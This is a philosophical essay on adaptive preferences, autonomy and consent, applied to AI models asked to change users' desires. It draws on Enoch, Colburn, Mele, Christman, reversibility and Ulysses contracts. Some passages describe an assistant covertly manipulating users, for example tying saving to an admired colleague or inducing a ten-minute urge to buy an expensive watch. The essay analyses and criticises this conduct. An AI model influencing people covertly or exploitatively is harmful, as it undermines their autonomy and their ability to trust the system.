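Enoch thinks some adaptive preferences lack autonomy. His main example is a young woman in a society where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than enough. She prefers to do the same, approves of this preference, and has no conflicting desire. Enoch finds it hard to believe that such thorough approval makes her more autonomous, as it may only show how deep the oppression goes.

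Enoch proposes that her preference falls short of autonomy if an injustice towards her helped to shape it in the appropriate way. He has two main reasons for looking to the preference's history rather than its content. First, if someone used unjust means to turn a person's bad preferences into good ones, the new preferences would have excellent content but still not be fully the person's own. Second, a woman might go hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a place where nobody expected it of her, without any failure of autonomy.

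The last phrase is vague, as Enoch admits, but he gives an example of what it excludes. A kidnapper holds a man for years in a room that happens to contain a piano, and the man comes to love playing. The kidnapping was a grave injustice, but its injustice had nothing to do with his taste for the piano, so the taste is his own. On this account, a preference is less autonomous the worse the injustice was and the more it contributed to the preference. A person can also make such a preference her own later, perhaps by endorsing it once she understands the injustice behind it, provided her reasons for endorsing it do not also come from the injustice.

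On this account, how much a person's consent justifies can depend on what led them to give it. Suppose the teenager is now a contented philosopher and lets you take her musical instruments. If she gave up music because she lacked the talent, her consent is valid and taking them isn't theft. If someone had lied to her about her talent, or deprived her of the chance to develop it, her consent may not have its full force, even if you had no part in it. The same reasoning applies to the employee, though he is giving up a desire rather than instruments. If he wants to lose the desire because someone has wronged him, his permission gives the assistant less justification for removing it than the smoker's does.

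Enoch adds that people can consent to one option over another without consenting to the set of options. Someone who takes the best of several bad jobs has not consented to having only bad jobs to choose from.

Enoch's theory makes judgements about autonomy depend on judgements about justice. If the theory of justice is demanding, few of anyone's preferences will be fully autonomous. Enoch accepts this and says the fault lies with the world, not his theory. He also thinks people can usually rely on clear cases of injustice without settling the controversial ones. An assistant that serves people with very different politics would probably have to do the same. It can treat racial discrimination as unjust, but its users will disagree about whether, for example, a religious upbringing wronged them.

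### In defence of adapting

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. On his view, a preference qualifies if the person reflects on it and stands by it, even if narrow options produced it. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), he also denies that Colburn has shown anything wrong with preferences that arise through hidden influence. Bruckner's test suits the many people who have accepted an ordinary career and would still endorse it however long they thought about it. It works less well for Enoch's hungry woman, who would also stand by her preference. Bruckner concedes that it is hard to say what kind of reflection should count, since people can reflect and still endorse something irrational.

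Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and others often dismiss this as adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes opposes this use of the idea in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes her reply to those who think it common sense that disability makes life less good, which is that in the 1950s most people thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight. Someone who calls a disabled woman's contentment sour grapes assumes that her life would be better without the disability, which is the point in dispute. An ambitious colleague might make the same kind of assumption if the employee said that he liked his present job.

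Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes preferences that are a bad guide to a person's interests from preferences that are a bad guide to just policy. She calls both nonautonomous, but only the first irrational. Suppose a wheelchair user doesn't want to visit the upper floor of a library that has no lift. She has plenty to read downstairs, so she may not be mistaken about her own interests. Still, the library can't use her preference as a reason not to install a lift.

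Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, goes further and argues that when an adaptive preference is troubling, something other than the adaptation itself always explains why. Enoch's examples largely support him. The fox has an adaptive preference but doesn't lack autonomy, because nobody wronged him. A person whose preferences someone else improved by unjust means lacks autonomy because of that injustice, even though they haven't adapted to narrow options.

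*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) defends the idea against Dorsey. It argues that some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive error, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their preference. The employee might have wanted the promotion because he valued responsibility, and might still say he values it, but now use the word for something his present job already offers. If people do this, adaptation can involve a mistake even where there is no injustice. But one would have to find the mistake in the particular case, so Dorsey's advice is still sound for an assistant. When a desire closely fits someone's narrow circumstances, the assistant has good reason to ask about it, though the answers may be unremarkable.

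### The charge of paternalism

Critics of adaptive preferences invite the charge of paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good, because they so often write about people whom others already ignore, such as poor women. If a woman says she wants her life as it is, and an expert replies that she wants it only because she is oppressed, the expert gives her another reason to feel that nobody listens to her.

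Nussbaum replies that her goal is capability, and that people remain free not to use the capabilities they have. On this view, a government should make sure that everyone can get enough to eat, but it should not stop anyone from fasting. This answers much of the charge, though she grants that her ideal of choice is more critical and reflective than the way many people actually reason. Khader wants helpers to work out with people what flourishing would mean for them before deciding what to change. She admits that this leaves the hard case of someone who still does not want to flourish after all the discussion.

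Enoch separates two values that people call autonomy. One is living by one's own deep commitments, which injustice can damage. The other, which he calls sovereignty, is having the final say over one's own affairs, and the hungry woman still has it. Overruling her would therefore take that say from her, even if her preference is not fully her own. He thinks a lack of autonomy only weakens one of the reasons against interfering and is not itself a reason to interfere. Other reasons against interfering remain, including that interventions often fail and that outsiders often can't tell what shaped a preference.

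An assistant is in a different position from a government because the employee has come to it for help, so Enoch's remarks on friendship fit the case better. He thinks people have reason to help a friend even with a somewhat unwise project, because this helps him write his own life story, but that the reason is weaker if injustice towards the friend produced the project. A weaker reason can still be enough to justify helping. Refusing outright would deny the employee the final say, but the assistant can ask him a few questions before it starts and still leave the decision to him.

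### The employee's promotion in three versions

The employee would type much the same request whether the promotion was impossible, merely difficult or blocked by prejudice, and he may not know which is true. Before helping him, the assistant needs to ask why he thinks he will never get the promotion.

Suppose first that the promotion is out of reach because the regional office he wanted to run was losing money and the firm has closed it. On Elster's account, the request is character planning and the risk is overshooting, so the assistant should help him find more to like in his present work without convincing him that all managers are fools or that ambition is childish. Enoch would find no injustice here, and therefore no defect in the man's consent. For Khader, his new preference is not adaptive if his present job allows him a decent life. Bruckner would have the assistant check that he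 stands by the change when he thinks it over. If he says that his present job is a good one, Barnes's argument gives the assistant reason not to treat this as a consolation he has invented. After a short conversation about these points, the assistant can help him make the change.

Now suppose he is wrong. He has applied twice and failed, and has concluded that he always will, but the firm turned him down because he lacked a qualification that takes six months to get. With invented numbers, suppose the promotion has a utility of 50 for him and the strain of trying again subtracts 5. He puts his chance at 2%, so the expected utility of trying is (0.02 × 50) − 5 = −4, and giving up looks sensible. If his real chance with the qualification is 40%, the expected utility is (0.4 × 50) − 5 = 15.

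The order of events matters a lot here. If the assistant removes the desire first, the promotion is worth 0 to him. When he later hears about the qualification, the value of trying is 0 − 5 = −5, so the good news no longer gives him a reason to apply. He could have corrected his belief with one email, but correcting it after the desire is gone will not bring the desire back. Before doing anything about what he wants, the assistant should therefore suggest that he ask the firm why it rejected him. None of the critics or defenders has reason to object to this. Dorsey could add that the false belief accounts for everything wrong with the request. If a manager had lied to him about his prospects, Enoch would also count that as an injustice.

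In the last version, the firm does not promote people with foreign names, and the man has worked this out. The views now give different advice. Elster's contrast raises no objection, because the man is still planning his character in Elster's sense. For Enoch, the change the man asks for would not be fully his own, because he wants it as a result of discrimination against him. On this view, the assistant should talk openly with him about the discrimination, since understanding it may allow him to make the new preference his own. Khader would warn against taking his request as a sign that he doesn't care about the promotion. She would have the assistant explore with him what he would want under fair conditions and whether he can change the conditions, perhaps through a union, a lawyer or another employer. For Nussbaum, the man would still have a claim to a fair chance after he stopped wanting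 the job.

Suppose the man has thought about this. He is three years from retirement, a legal case could take two of them, and he would rather spend the time with his grandchildren than lie awake over the firm. Bruckner would say that the man's preference has survived reflection. Enoch could agree that the man should have the assistant's help, because he is choosing the best of the options the firm has left him, and taking that option away too would, in Enoch's words, add "insult to injury". So the assistant should help him, but not by persuading him that the firm treated him fairly. That belief would be false, and he may one day want to give evidence for a younger colleague who complains.

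## The view that the process must be free of hidden influence

Enoch asks whether an injustice lies behind a preference. Other philosophers also look at a preference's past, but they ask about the process that produced it, whether or not anyone acted unjustly. On this historical view, a desire is a person's own only if it arose in the right way. Two people could want the same thing and approve of wanting it just as firmly, yet the desire might be only one person's own.

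### Two people with the same values

The main argument for the historical view comes from stories by the philosopher Alfred Mele. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) retells one. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals as a boy but felt guilty about it, so he worked on himself until he enjoyed it wholeheartedly. Beth was petty and somewhat cruel at school, and spent years making herself kind. One night, while Beth sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and puts Chuck's in their place, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. The wish surprises her, but when she thinks it over, she finds it fits everything she now values. She concludes that she has finally seen through morality, wants to act on the wish, and does so.

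Chuck and Beth now have the same values and both endorse them, so a test that looks only at their present states of mind must treat them alike. Yet most people want to say that Chuck's cruelty is his own and Beth's is not. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) concludes that the difference must lie in their histories. Weimer points out that Beth need not have lost her ability to reflect, which might otherwise explain the difference. The psychologists only had to make the new values so central that she uses them to judge everything else and seldom judges the values themselves.

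### Dworkin's procedural independence

Dworkin's demand that people come to identify with their desires in an acceptable way goes back to a 1976 article on behaviour control. There he required procedural independence, which means that a desire must form without influences that bypass or subvert the person's own reflection. In a later statement, quoted in Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), he rules out influences that make the process of identifying with a desire "in some way alien to the individual".

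The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts procedural independence with substantive independence, which also requires that a person be free of other people's control when forming desires and plans. For example, a woman might think clearly for two years and then join a convent with a strict vow of obedience. She chose the convent with procedural independence but gave up much of her substantive independence by taking the vow.

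Dworkin's examples of violations of this condition include hypnotic suggestion, subliminal influence and coercive persuasion. He thought a full account would need a principle for separating influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them. Colburn notes that Dworkin admitted he could not supply one. A good teacher and a cult leader both change how a student thinks, and without such a principle, we can't use procedural independence to explain why the cult leader's influence is worse.

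### Christman's test

Christman's remedy makes a desire's autonomy depend on the person's own reaction to its history, and it has changed over the years. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's 1991 version. In that version, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to it. The lack of resistance also must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the person's reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

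Christman soon noticed a difficulty with his 1991 test. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he wrote that he might love being able to play the piano but hate what his crotchety old teacher put him through. The 1991 test seems to imply that this love of the piano is not autonomous, because he would have resisted the lessons. By 2007, according to Weimer, Christman was instead asking whether the person would feel alienated from the desire itself after reflecting on it in light of an adequate account of its history. The pianist would not feel alienated from his love of the piano, even after reflecting on the lessons.

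The two tests also give different results for the smoker whose assistant secretly kept reminding him of his father's death. He would have resisted had he known, so his new dislike of cigarettes fails the 1991 test. But he doesn't want his craving back, so the dislike probably passes the 2007 test.

Beth's case is harder for Christman's test to handle. Weimer objects that a person's present state of mind determines how they would react to learning their history. If someone told Beth about the psychologists, she would judge the news by Chuck's values and might well be grateful. Christman's test is therefore most useful when an influence has changed one desire and the person can still judge that change by their other values.

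### Mele and bypassing

Mele himself asks whether the process bypassed the person's capacities for control over their mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise their values. His account doesn't depend on the person's reaction. In Weimer's summary, a person is compelled to hold a value if they acquired it through such bypassing and cannot in practice shed it as a result. Mele makes an exception for people who arranged the compulsion themselves. Beth did not arrange hers, so on his account her new values are not authentically her own.

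Bypassing cannot be enough by itself, because it probably happens to everyone. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco, 2022) discusses Mele's example of Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months but feels an urge to eat one a few times a day. He can always resist but occasionally doesn't. A manipulator then uses subliminal messages to give him one such urge a day, and Carl gives in about 5% of the time. It is hard to believe that his responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the messages caused that particular urge. Mele's later condition for excusing people therefore applies to sudden and radical changes to their values. It covers Beth but helps little with a chatbot that changes someone slightly every evening.

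On Mele's view, a process can undermine someone's control even if nobody is behind it. De Marco considers a case by Xiaofei Liu in which a machine that no one designed or controls sends out random radio signals, which shape a man's character and lead him to kill someone. Theories that focus on a manipulator have trouble explaining what is wrong here, whereas theories of bypassing at least let us examine what the signals did to him. The same is true of an assistant that changes people's desires through an unintended side effect of its training.

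### Colburn's covert influence

Colburn proposes a principle of the kind Dworkin wanted. For him, autonomy is deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge her aims valuable if she reflects on them, and any such reflection must be independent. She doesn't need to have actually reflected. A gifted geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research may never have compared the two careers, but could explain her choice if asked.

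In Colburn's view, a person lacks independence if her commitment results from covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains the commitment only as long as she doesn't know that it does. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film and people come out at the interval wanting some. A woman in the queue says she fancies raspberry ripple. She is sincere, but she wants it because of the adverts.

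If the cinema put up a notice about the adverts, her desire might survive, but she could no longer treat it as an ordinary preference if the adverts were its only explanation. She would either find other reasons to want ice cream, such as the heat, or disown the desire and be left with an unwelcome craving. Crisp thinks much ordinary advertising also relies on people not seeing how it works. A customer says she buys a brand of cosmetics to look good, when the adverts have really linked it to her unconscious desire for adventure. If the company said openly that people with a sense of adventure should use its cosmetics, customers would laugh.

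Colburn argues that covert influence undermines autonomy because the true explanation of what a person wants or does then leaves out her own account of what she values. He would say that he plays the harp because he set himself to learn it years ago and because playing it well is worthwhile, and a friend would explain it in much the same way. But no one would explain the woman's sudden wish for ice cream by describing what is good about the ice cream.

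An influence can be unconscious without being hidden in the sense that matters here. Suppose a woman loves sailing because her grandfather took her out in his dinghy when she was four, but she has never made the connection. When a cousin points it out, she says "of course", and her love of sailing still has the same explanation. The influence didn't depend on her being unaware of it.

This lets Colburn distinguish adaptation from character planning, which he could not do with Elster's three contrasts. The fox thinks the grapes are sour because he can't reach them. If he realised that this was his only reason, he could not go on thinking them sour on that basis, so the influence is covert. The employee who sets out to lose his ambition can know why it faded, and the explanation remains true. The same distinction applies to Friedman's obedient wife. If her wish to have only obedient desires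 has a covert explanation, the changes it brings about are adaptive, even though the wish is a second-order desire.

Colburn doesn't claim that the absence of covert influence is enough for independence, and the case of the employee whose firm won't promote people with foreign names suggests that it isn't. The employee is fully aware of the discrimination when he plans his character, so nothing is hidden from him. In a note, Colburn mentions the philosopher David Zimmerman's worry that Elster cannot distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which a person with drastically reduced options deliberately gets rid of the desires that make her unhappy. Looking for covert influence doesn't distinguish them either, so one would also need something like Enoch's question about injustice.

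### The saver's go-ahead

The saver told her assistant to go ahead without knowing what methods it would use. In a note, Colburn considers almost the same situation, in which someone who has failed at open character planning might turn to a master of covert preference change. Colburn says that the means would then be covert but the crucial decision would not be. Mele similarly makes an exception for people who arrange their own compulsion. So her consent has some weight under both of the accounts most concerned with hidden processes.

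Her ignorance may not undermine her consent either. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor argues, against the usual view in medical ethics, that ignorance does not compromise a person's autonomy when deciding. If he is right, the decision to go ahead could be fully hers. But the desire she ends up with might still not be her own. That seems to depend on what the assistant does.

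Suppose the assistant often asks the saver what she would like to be doing at seventy, and brings back details she has mentioned, such as an allotment and her sister's house by the sea. After two months she can picture that life and no longer feels cold about it. The exercise might have failed if the assistant had announced it on the first day, because she would have felt self-conscious. But when it explains afterwards what it was doing, she goes on caring about that life because she still wants the allotment. Colburn's definition leaves it slightly unclear whether an influence is covert if it only has to stay hidden at first. In the cinema example, though, he focuses on what happens when the person finds out, and by that standard the saver's desire is independent.

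Now suppose that the assistant has noticed how much she admires a colleague, and for weeks it mentions saving alongside the qualities she admires in him. She starts to save, and says that she values security. If she learned how the assistant had influenced her, she would find the connection silly, and would have to find another reason to care about her old age or stop caring. This influence is covert even though she gave general consent. She knew that something would influence her, but that doesn't explain why saving now matters to her.

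Her consent does matter in other ways. She can't complain that the assistant acted without asking, and she bears some responsibility for the outcome. But because she doesn't know the method, she can't tell whether the assistant is going beyond what she requested, for example by making her anxious about every meal out with friends. Her new desire is also fragile, because one candid answer from the assistant could end it, perhaps years into a pension plan.

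So if the method would still work once disclosed, the assistant can wait to tell her about it, with little loss of autonomy. If it wouldn't, the assistant should say so before it starts, even if it won't describe the method. She might reply that she would rather have a pension than understand her own motives. That is a coherent choice, and perhaps a sensible one, but she would be giving up some autonomy over this desire in exchange for security.

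### Everyone starts from somewhere

Cyr objects to the historical view using Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Brain damage has left a man named Mark unable to feel pleasure, and doctors give him an artificial network modelled on the brains of 4,000 dead men. He can adjust his own tastes with an imaginary slider, and he uses it to fall in love with a woman who walks into the bookshop where he works. He worries that the choice wasn't really his. Later he reflects that his parents and millions of ancestors were in his head already, so 4,000 more men hardly matter. Cyr agrees, arguing that nobody controls the character they start life with, so if people can ever act freely, they must be able to do so from a character they didn't choose.

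This is a good argument against the view that a desire must have no outside causes, but Dworkin and Colburn object only to certain kinds of influence. Beth also differs from a child. She already had values, and had worked for them, when the psychologists took them away, while a child's upbringing doesn't replace an earlier self.

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, goes further. He argues that it would be reasonable to blame Beth if she maliciously hurt someone after her transformation, because her action would show ill will towards that person, wherever the ill will came from. Frankfurt reaches the same conclusion because he thinks the causes of higher-order desires don't matter. Talbert may well be right about blame. But the victim's grounds for resentment depend on how Beth now regards him, while Beth's complaint against the psychologists is about what they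 did to her, so someone can accept Talbert's conclusion and still think that Beth isn't governing herself.

### Histories that people cannot trace

Colburn's test doesn't require people to know where their desires came from. That requirement would make it useless, since hardly anyone could say this about most of their desires. The man with the job offer needn't know why his career came to matter more to him during the conversation, as long as the explanation could still hold if he learned it. If the assistant had simply reminded him how bored he is at work, he could agree that this was what moved him, but he probably couldn't if it had mentioned his partner only in gloomy sentences.

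It is harder to find out what would happen in such a case. Christman concedes that hypothetical tests are "notoriously problematic", because irrelevant accidents can affect the answer. The man might react badly to the truth because he slept badly or because the person telling him is rude. He might also invent a respectable reason on the spot and sincerely believe he had it all along. These problems make the historical view hard to apply to a particular person. They are less serious for a company checking a method, since it can explain the method to many users afterwards and see whether the new desire tends to last.

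### Servile desires with clean histories

A person can also form a slavish desire by a faultless process. Hill's Deferential Wife might have read widely, considered other ways to live, and decided without pressure that her husband's wishes should come first. Dworkin and Christman accept that such a desire can be autonomous. Vice disagrees and argues that people can meet both of Dworkin's conditions, identification and procedural independence, without being autonomous.

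Those who agree with her often add a requirement of substantive independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, autonomy may then be open only to people whose way of life is acceptable from a particular political point of view. The woman in the convent would not count as autonomous, however carefully she chose. An assistant with users of every religion and none therefore has a strong reason to judge the process that formed a desire rather than the desire's content. It can still ask the Deferential Wife how she came to her view, since saying that she wants to defer does not explain how she came to want it.

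Mele gives a different example of how a clean history may not be enough for autonomy. Alice, a specialist in addiction, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience firsthand. Later she judges that the experiment is too dangerous, but finds that she can't get rid of the craving. Although she developed the craving autonomously, it is no longer autonomous. Weimer concludes from this that people need continuing control over their desires as well as a say in how those desires began.

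### Value shifts within one domain

Most of these examples involve a change to a whole character or a single craving. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies the historical view to the values a person uses in one area of work or life. It focuses on AI systems that support decisions, such as those doctors use for diagnosis. A doctor might absorb a system's priorities about which patients to worry about, yet remain just as autonomous in politics and at home.

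Earlier work asked whether such a system leads people to act against the values they have at the time, as when a manager who believes in fairness relies on a biased tool to sort job applications. Buijsman and colleagues add that the values themselves may change. They suggest that such a change can be authentic only if the person could, in principle, become aware of it. Otherwise the person can't judge whether the new values fit the commitments most central to who they are. If many small changes go unnoticed, someone could end up with values that conflict with those commitments. They think this would be harder to repair than a lost skill, because the person would have to work out which of two competing sets of values was really theirs.

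They support the argument with experiments on bias and opinion. In one, by Vicente and Matute, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system and went on making more errors of the same kind after the help stopped. The experiment shows that an influence can outlast the assistance, but it covered only one further task, and misclassifying an image is a mistake about facts rather than values. Buijsman and colleagues say they are postulating the slow build-up of inauthentic values. They do give evidence that people overlook such influences, but their condition concerns whether people could notice them. A doctor who hasn't realised that she now worries less about older patients might see it at once if a colleague showed her last year's referrals. By Colburn's standard, her shift would be covert only if it could not persist after that conversation.

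Buijsman and colleagues recommend helping people notice hidden influence. They propose "positive friction", which means design choices that deliberately interrupt people's use of a system so that they stop and reflect. They also want systems to adapt to the user's values, so that the user doesn't drift towards the system's. They say that positive friction needs more testing, but it would be easy to try with the man who has the job offer. Before the conversation, the assistant could ask him to write down how much his career and his partner's wishes each matter to him. At the end, it could show him what he wrote and ask whether anything has changed and why.

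## The view that a change must be reversible

On the reversibility view, a change to a person's desires respects their autonomy only if they can undo it later. The other tests depend on where a desire came from or what the person thinks of it now. But a person can approve of a change, understand the method and face no injustice, and still make a mistake. The employee who gives up his ambition after careful thought, for example, may find two years later that contentment bores him.

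### Why people would want a way back

The best argument for the view is that people are bad at predicting what they will be glad to want. Enoch mentions research in which colostomy patients turned out happier than they had expected. Predicting their reaction to a new desire is even harder for people, because they have to guess how they will judge things with desires they don't yet have.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 75% chance that contentment would suit the employee, and that losing his ambition would leave him 10 units better off if it does and 40 units worse off if it doesn't. If he can't go back, the expected value is (0.75 × 10) − (0.25 × 40) = −2.5, so he should keep his ambition. If he would notice a mistake early and could recover his ambition, so that the mistake left him only 4 units worse off, the expected value is 7.5 − (0.25 × 4) = 6.5. Even if the assistant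 can't improve his forecast, it may be able to reduce the harm from a wrong one.

Liberal philosophers have long defended the freedom to change course. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to do almost anything that harms only themselves, but he made an exception for selling oneself into slavery. His reason was that we normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and someone who sells himself gives up all further use of it. John Rawls held that citizens have a fundamental interest in being able to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Will Kymlicka added that people can be wrong about what is worth doing, so they need to be able to examine and change their aims.

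*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Ruan worries that an AI system could pursue the aim someone gave it while gradually narrowing that person's ability to revise the aim. For example, if a woman asks an assistant to get her through a marathon, it might fill her weekends with training and her evenings with running clubs until she no longer considers doing anything else. Ruan contrasts satisfying a preference that a system has induced with pursuing an "informed, reflectively endorsed, and revisable commitment". Ruan also requires that people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, and be able to refuse or leave. The article proposes a theory of what economies should value and offers no evidence on how often AI systems narrow people's aims.

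### What "reversible" can mean

People who call a change reversible may mean that the old desire can be restored, that the person could still come to want it restored, or that the person can easily stop using the assistant. A change can be reversible in one of these senses but not the others.

In Egan's story, Mark adjusts his tastes with an imaginary slider. Suppose he sets it so that he loves his job in the bookshop and is horrified by the thought of touching the slider again. He could restore any of his old tastes in a second, but he would never want to.

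Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him stop loving a woman who has left him, and it works. A year later she writes to say that she made a mistake. He badly wants to love her again, and he tries, but he feels only friendly toward her.

A person can leave an assistant without reversing the change in her desires. The saver could delete hers in ten seconds, but she would go on caring about her old age. For the lonely woman, leaving may be harder than reversing the change. She might still wish she preferred her friends, and a few good evenings with them might restore that preference. But if they have stopped calling, she would first have to get through some empty evenings, and the sadness at parting that Kirk and colleagues measured suggests that this could be hard.

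A promise that users can leave at any time therefore protects them much less than it seems to. The employee's calculation came out well only if he assumed that he would notice his mistake and could then correct it, so he must be able both to want his ambition back and to get it back. It is hard to check whether someone could still want an old desire back, because a person who can't won't complain. A system that keeps reinforcing the new desire makes this problem worse, which is one form of lock-in.

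### Having a child

Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a child. He has a close group of friends and helps run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and he prefers this life to a parent's. He also knows that if he adopted, he would come to love the child and would prefer being a parent.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences like this transformative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, they change people epistemically, by teaching them what something is like when they could learn this only by going through it, and personally, by changing what they care about. Falling in love is one of its examples. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out that many parents come to prefer having had their particular child, and that a person's higher-order preferences may also change.

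Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about such choices before Paul. Her 2006 essay *Big Decisions* compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. According to an article from Oxford University Press (2021), the difficulty with the largest decisions is that people have to weigh the costs and benefits using their present beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit called their rationality base, but a big decision changes that base irreversibly.

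Parenthood is irreversible in every sense. A father can't stop caring about his child, he would be appalled if someone offered to make him stop, and leaving would badly hurt both him and the child. Yet hardly anyone thinks that adults give up their autonomy by choosing to have children. A change can therefore respect autonomy without being reversible.

A defender of the view could reply that the father can still revise his politics, his career and his ideas about raising children, so he keeps the general capacity that Rawls wanted to protect. This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that each change must be reversible. If only the general capacity matters, the view would allow an assistant to permanently remove almost any single desire.

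Another of Pettigrew's examples suggests that irreversibility isn't what makes a change manipulative. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child when he is firmly opposed to it, and he later says he is happy that it did. Neither he nor a father who adopted after thinking it over for a year can go back, but only the first man was manipulated. Irreversibility doesn't explain why he was wronged, though it may make the wrong worse, since he can't recover the life he would have chosen.

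### Learning to love music

Some people set out to acquire values that they will never want to give up. One example in Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She can't yet hear what is good about it, and may have to bribe herself to sit through a symphony. She acts on reasons that she only partly understands and expects to understand better later. If she comes to love the music, she won't want to go back to being bored by it, and it would be odd to ask her teacher to make the change reversible.

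Callard's account does support a more modest demand, that people have chances to turn back during the change. Aspiration is slow and the aspirant does much of the work, so the music student can drop the class in the third week if she thinks it was a mistake. Callard also sees becoming a parent as a long process of learning to value something rather than a single leap. An assistant can leave people the same chances to turn back by working gradually and telling them what it is doing. The saver resembles the music student because she wants to care about something that doesn't move her now. But she doesn't know what her assistant is doing, so she can't tell when she has reached a point where she might want to stop.

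### Desires that go away by themselves

Brief temptations reverse on their own. Pettigrew mentions gamblers who become willing to lose far more money as soon as they sit down at the poker table. Their old preferences return when they leave, but any money they lost is still gone.

An assistant could exploit a requirement that changes be reversible. Suppose it makes a customer want an expensive watch for just the ten minutes she needs to pay. By the evening she has no interest in watches, and she could easily stop using the assistant. The change in her desire was fully reversible, but it did not respect her autonomy. If the company made the purchase reversible too, by offering a refund, she would still have a complaint about how the assistant treated her.

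### The app at 12:59

People who expect to be tempted sometimes limit their own later options, which is called precommitment. Pettigrew's social media example shows why this can be sensible. At one o'clock he most wants to spend five minutes online, would next prefer not to log on, and least wants to spend thirty minutes. Once he has logged on, he prefers thirty minutes to five, and five to none. By 1:31, when he has logged off, his original ranking has returned.

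If he does what he most prefers at each moment, he logs on at one o'clock and is still there at 1:05. He ends up with thirty minutes, which he ranks last both before and afterwards. If he foresees this, he will not log on, and will get his second choice. He could instead resolve to log off after five minutes and stick to the plan. Pettigrew doubts a general rule of this kind, because someone who always followed earlier plans could never act on a new preference, and it isn't clear why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much power. Finally, he could install an app at 12:59 that will log him off after five minutes. He then gets his first choice, less whatever the app costs him.

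Pettigrew asks whether the app reduces the man's autonomy. If autonomy belongs to each temporary self, the app takes away the option the man most wants at 1:05, but if it belongs to the whole person, the app helps him run his life in a way he will mostly endorse. Pettigrew leaves the question open, but the rankings he describes give some support to the app. Without it, a man who knew himself well would not log on at all, yet even at 1:05 he prefers five minutes to none. So if the app costs little, it gives him a better result than staying away, by his rankings before, during and after the visit.

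This is a difficulty for the reversibility view because the app serves his autonomy by briefly stopping him from acting on a change of mind.

### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be let go. Some people with bipolar disorder make a similar arrangement, known as a self-binding directive or Ulysses contract. While they are well, they ask clinicians to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse treatment then.

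Writers disagree about when such a request should prevail. Under the model in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, clinicians may enforce a directive only once the person has lost the capacity to make treatment decisions. But *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that Ulysses contracts for these patients usually apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent.

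In Washington State, a hospital can act on a person's advance consent to admission over her current refusal only if she is incapacitated. The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023) requires people to state in the directive whether they want to be able to revoke it while incapacitated. Suppose a woman has given up that right and consented in advance to hospital treatment, but now refuses admission. The hospital may admit her under the directive only if two professionals find that she is incapacitated, one of them records in writing that no less restrictive setting would do, and her agent, if she has named one, consents. Staff must reassess her capacity within 120 hours, and if they miss the deadline, the law treats her as having capacity. The hospital can't keep her under the directive for more than 14 days in any 21-day period. Even within that limit, if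 she asks to leave and acts on that request, the hospital must let her go unless the separate law on involuntary commitment applies.

Many patients support self-binding. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the reasons that 565 people with bipolar disorder gave for their views. Self-binding was endorsed by 82%, mostly because illness distorts their thinking, and rejected by 12%. Among those who rejected it, 40% said that their thinking when unwell was valid. The true level of support may be lower, because only about 6% of the people who received the survey completed it, and its question began by telling them that some people think self-binding is a good idea.

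Evidence from actual use is much scarcer. Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) published what they believe is the first case report, *Ulysses looks back*. A woman they call Jessica wrote a plan asking for timely treatment if she became manic, so that she would not lose the new job she was about to start. She described following her plan as "me being my best friend". When she became manic, she rejected the plan and said she had written it while depressed. This was partly true, because low mood had interrupted the drafting, but she finished it after recovering and recorded the improvement in it. Clinicians detained her under the Mental Health Act. Almost a year later, when she was well, she said they had been right to follow her earlier wishes. Of at least 13 professionals who dealt with her during the crisis, only two used the plan.

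English law does not specifically provide for self-binding. Dutch law has done so since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that few people have completed a directive. The researchers interviewed 21 people, including seven patients with directives, and found that a crisis can develop before a court gives its approval. The interviewees didn't raise the philosophers' worry that a directive leaves no room for a change of mind. That is weak evidence against the worry, since people who object to self-binding are unlikely to have signed a directive.

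Dutch law also lists restoring a patient's autonomy among the aims of compulsory care. In *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, Nauta and Meynen (2025) find this idea valuable but report that the law has not yet reduced coercion as lawmakers hoped.

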